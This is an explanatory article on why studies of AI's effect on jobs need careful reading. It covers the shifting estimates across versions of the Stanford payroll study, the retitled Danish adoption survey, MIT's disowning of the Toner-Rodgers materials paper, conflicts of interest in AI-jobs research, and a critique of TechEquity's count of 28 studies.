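Economists usually release research on AI and jobs as working papers, which no journal has yet accepted. Peer review, in which other researchers vet a paper for a journal, can take years, and by then the data would be old. Newspapers report on the working paper, and its authors keep revising it afterward. RFBerlin, the institute that published the latest version of Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish adoption study, warns that its papers are often preliminary or incomplete and have not been peer reviewed.

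Between versions, researchers may add newer data, drop some firms, correct job titles or add a control. News stories rarely mention these changes, but they can alter the result. Suppose one large firm cuts its young programmers from 1,000 to 900, while 20 small firms each go from 10 to 13. Across all the firms, employment of young programmers falls from 1,200 to 1,160, or about 3%. If the researchers keep only firms with at least 50 young programmers, it falls by 10%. They may have a good reason to exclude small firms, where employment figures are volatile, but the 10% then applies only to large firms.

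### From 13% to 19%

The Stanford payroll study has had three headline figures in a year.

| Version | Data end | Headline shortfall | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Regression that adjusts for firm-level shocks |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | Regression that adjusts for firm-level shocks |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | Simple comparison of employment growth |

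Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the simple comparison gave a shortfall of 15% with the July 2025 data, so by that method the shortfall grew by four points to reach 19%. The earlier 13% figure came from a different method, so the six-point difference between 13% and 19% partly reflects the change in method.

The two methods measure different things. The regression compares young workers in more and less exposed occupations at the same firm. If a consultancy whose staff are mostly in exposed occupations cuts its young workers by a fifth in every occupation, the simple gap widens but the regression estimate doesn't change. That helps if the consultancy made the cuts because it lost a big client, but if it made them because of AI, the regression misses part of AI's effect.

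The regression results have also changed. The table shows employment of 22- to 25-year-olds relative to the least exposed fifth of occupations, in log points. A fall of 11.7 log points is a fall of 11%. The p-value is the chance of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if there were no real difference.

| Data and filter | Most exposed fifth | Second most exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 release, strict filter | −11.7 (p = 0.02) | −10.5 (p = 0.02) |
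| August 2026 release, same strict filter | −5.3 (p = 0.26) | −12.8 (p = 0.02) |
| August 2026 release, looser filter | −6.8 (p = 0.03) | −11.3 (p = 0.003) |

The strict filter keeps only firms with enough young workers in every period and every exposure group. Under that filter, the estimate for the most exposed fifth has more than halved and is no longer statistically significant. A journalist could use the same study to report either that the effect had grown from 13% to 19% or that it had more than halved.

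Between the two releases, Brynjolfsson and colleagues added 11 months of data, improved the matching of job titles to exposure scores, and filled in many missing occupations from workers' other records. The newer months probably didn't shrink the estimate, because the simple gap widened over that time. The other two changes are a more likely cause, and the researchers say the within-firm estimates were the most sensitive to them.

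The result changed less than the loss of significance suggests. The p-values imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly −22 to −2 log points for the old estimate and −15 to +4 for the new one, so both are compatible with a fall of about 10 log points. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth has held up well, but it is now larger than the estimate for the most exposed fifth, which counts against the claim that more exposure means more harm.

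One of the repairs may also affect the simpler figures. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations falls by 12% when the researchers fill gaps using a worker's later job titles as well as earlier ones, but by 7% when they use only earlier titles. Someone hired in 2022 without a title has had years to acquire one, while someone hired in May 2026 has had a month. Using later titles may therefore add more people to the start of the period than to the end, which would exaggerate the fall. If this happens equally in less exposed occupations, it would affect the gap between the groups less.

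The text has changed along with the numbers. In November 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that exposure had not meaningfully predicted young people's employment before language models came into wide use, and that worsening education during the pandemic did not drive their results. The 2026 version reports a large swing in exposed occupations before ChatGPT, and a gap that halves after controlling for education. Anyone who cites the study as having ruled out these explanations is using an old version.

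The November version also describes its main result as both a 16% decline and a fall of 15 log points, but a fall of 15 log points is a 14% decline (1 − e^−0.15). The researchers may have converted it in the wrong direction, because 16% is how far the less exposed group would be above the more exposed one (e^0.15 − 1).

Brynjolfsson and colleagues deserve credit for disclosing most of this. They reran the old filter on the new data, published the estimate that had lost its significance in an appendix, and explained why the headline measure had changed. Without that appendix, outsiders could not have known that the original regression result had weakened.

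### One Danish survey, two titles

The Danish adoption study changed its title and emphasis, but its main finding stayed the same. The first version was titled *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025).

| | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* | *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* |
| Pay and hours records end | June 2024 | December 2024 |
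| Average effect on pay and hours | None found, above 1% ruled out | None found, above 2% ruled out |
| Emphasis | No sign of imminent transformation | Work changes before pay and hours do |

Both estimates are close to zero, and the newer one is less precise, so the change from 1% to 2% doesn't mean that the estimated effect doubled.

In 2025, the researchers stressed how small the gains from chatbots had been. Users reported saving 2.8% of their working time on average, and an estimated 3–7% of that gain was passed on to them as higher pay. In 2026, the researchers put more weight on employers' AI initiatives, new tasks and moves between occupations. They also added a test of whether workplaces that encourage chatbots had cut early-career jobs.

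Both titles fit the evidence. But someone who finds one article about "small labor market effects" and another about "early labor market transformation" may think two Danish studies disagree, even though both use the same survey of 25,000 workers.

### The paper that MIT disowned

Revising a study can't fix it if nobody else can confirm its data. In late 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a paper about an AI tool that proposes new materials. The paper reported that a large American company had given the tool to 1,018 scientists in three waves from May 2022, with the order chosen at random. It also reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. According to the paper, output rose by 81%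 among the top tenth of scientists and barely changed among the bottom third, and 82% of the scientists were less satisfied with their work.

The field had lacked a study with random assignment in a real laboratory. BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a blog post by a materials scientist, recounts that Daron Acemoglu called the work "fantastic" and David Autor said he was "floored". They praised it even though the results went against Autor's hope that AI would narrow inequality and Acemoglu's doubts about productivity, as Dugan and Lahart point out in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, an investigation for the Wall Street Journal.

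In January 2025, the computer scientist Charles Elkan wrote to Acemoglu and Autor with doubts about the paper. They took the case to MIT, which began a confidential review in February. On 16 May, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". The two professors said nobody should rely on the findings.

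MIT did not publish the details of its review, citing student privacy laws. Dugan and Lahart conclude that Toner-Rodgers appears to have invented the whole study. He told fellow students that the data were real and that he had faked only the agreement to use them. Corning and 3M, the two companies Elkan thought large enough to fit the description, told the newspaper they had not run the experiment or shared data with Toner-Rodgers.

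Readers could have noticed several warning signs in the paper:

- **The company.** Few American firms employ over a thousand scientists to discover materials, and this one supposedly spread them fairly evenly across metals, polymers, ceramics and biomaterials. Elkan wondered why a firm with such a valuable tool would keep quiet about it.
- **The records.** Toner-Rodgers claimed to have test results for every stage of the work and more than 1.6 million entries from scientists' activity logs. It was a remarkable amount for a company to hand to one student.
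- **The results.** Nearly every test gave a clear answer. The firm even dismissed 3% of its researchers in the final month, and 83% of them came from the quarter with the weakest judgement, just as his theory implied.
- **The arithmetic.** An appendix table marks an estimate of 0.195 with a standard error of 0.105 as significant at the 1% level. That is only 1.86 standard errors from zero, which misses even the usual 5% level.

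None of these signs proves fraud. Honest researchers also study unnamed firms and make mistakes in tables, and the signs look more obvious in hindsight. BS Detector argues that the paper would have passed peer review if it had attracted less attention, because the clearest problems concerned materials science and the reviewers would have been economists.

Other evidence was not public. Dugan and Lahart obtained an April 2024 draft in which the scientists worked in 421 teams. By September, the number of teams had fallen to 221, and the share of idea generation that the tool handled had fallen from "more than three-quarters" to 57%. Toner-Rodgers had also apparently registered the web address corningresearch.com, which Corning took control of after a complaint.

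The paper kept spreading while MIT investigated. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists a European Central Bank publication dated 1 April 2025 and a Congressional Research Service publication dated 27 March 2025 that referred to it, both weeks after the review began. Someone who sees the 44% figure in an official report today may not know that MIT has disowned its source. The case isn't evidence that AI fails to help scientists, because a study without trustworthy data can't show whether AI helps them or not.

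### Interests and access

No AI company paid for the Toner-Rodgers paper. Toner-Rodgers listed funding from an American government fellowship and an MIT fund, and said the university had given ethics approval for his survey. Funding alone therefore doesn't show whether a result is reliable. If the people behind a study have a financial interest in its result, that is a reason to look for the same finding from someone who doesn't.

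It is often hard to tell which findings a company would prefer. An AI company may want customers to believe that its product can do a great deal of work, and regulators to believe that it eliminates few jobs. Anthropic's researchers found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers exposed to AI, although the company's chief executive had predicted large job losses. AI companies' usage records also cover only their own users. Humlum and Vestergaard designed their survey to fill that gap.

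Google also has a stake in whether people blame AI for lost jobs, and the interest-rate explanation comes from two of its economists, Iscenko and Curto Millet. The useful response was to test the explanation, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues did at the two economists' suggestion.

In the Stanford study, conflicts of interest are a smaller concern than access to the data. ADP supplied the payroll records, and a payroll provider has no obvious reason to prefer one answer about AI. ADP also supports the Stanford Digital Economy Lab as a corporate affiliate and sponsors an unrelated project there. It can review the paper to protect confidential information, which is a narrower right than approving the findings.

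But outsiders can't inspect the records. The team publishes monthly results by occupation and offers its code on request, so others can check how it calculated the headline gap. They can't check how it filled in missing job titles or rerun the within-firm regression with another filter. Even the Stanford team can't identify the firms, so it can't link them to records of AI adoption.

Closed data also make disagreements harder to settle. Lambert and Schindler, who attribute much of the decline in junior hiring to remote work, gave their measure of remote work to Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford, who repeated the analysis on ADP's records and got the opposite result. Lambert and Schindler would need ADP's permission to examine those records and find out why.

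The best available check is to look for the same pattern in data from another source. Official data support the direction of the Stanford result for young workers, but not its size. The Stanford result therefore has far more support than the Toner-Rodgers paper had, but the 19% figure still depends on data from one company's clients.

### A count of 28 studies

Reviews can help readers who don't have time to check each study, but reviewers have points of view too. On its website *AI & Jobs*, the American advocacy group TechEquity examines 28 of the publications that news and opinion articles cite most often, and sorts them by conclusion.

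| Conclusion | Studies |
|---|---|
| AI is causing or will cause significant job losses | 13 |
| Unclear whether, when or how AI will displace jobs | 13 |
| New jobs and opportunities will offset any losses | 2 |

More than half of the 13 studies in the first group used an AI model to judge which tasks AI could do. TechEquity objects that the model is sometimes the same one being evaluated, and that employers won't necessarily replace a worker just because AI can do one of their tasks. Both criticisms are sound, and researchers who build exposure scores have made similar points.

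Other parts of the review are weaker. The first group combines forecasts with measurements of what has already happened, so readers can't tell from the count of 13 how many studies found actual losses. TechEquity also describes exposure as a judgement that AI could do a task as well as an expert or better. The most widely used scores are based on whether AI could halve the time a task takes, which is a much lower bar.

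The paper says that the most rigorous studies are the most uncertain and that readers are less likely to have seen them in headlines. But it chose all 28 studies because the press cites them so often, and the uncertain group is as large as the alarming one. It also counts going beyond exposure data as a mark of rigour. Many of the alarming predictions are based on exposure scores, so the link between rigour and uncertainty comes partly from that definition.

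TechEquity openly wants workers to act. It tells them that "none of this is inevitable" and that many layoffs attributed to AI had nothing to do with machines. Companies do have reasons to exaggerate AI's role, but that doesn't establish how many layoffs AI caused. The group's standpoint doesn't refute its criticisms, just as Google's doesn't refute its economists' work.

Counting how many studies reach each conclusion would be a poor guide even if the reviewer were impartial. If ten of the studies relied on the same exposure scores, an error in those scores could make them all wrong, and a single study with good employment records could be better evidence than all ten.
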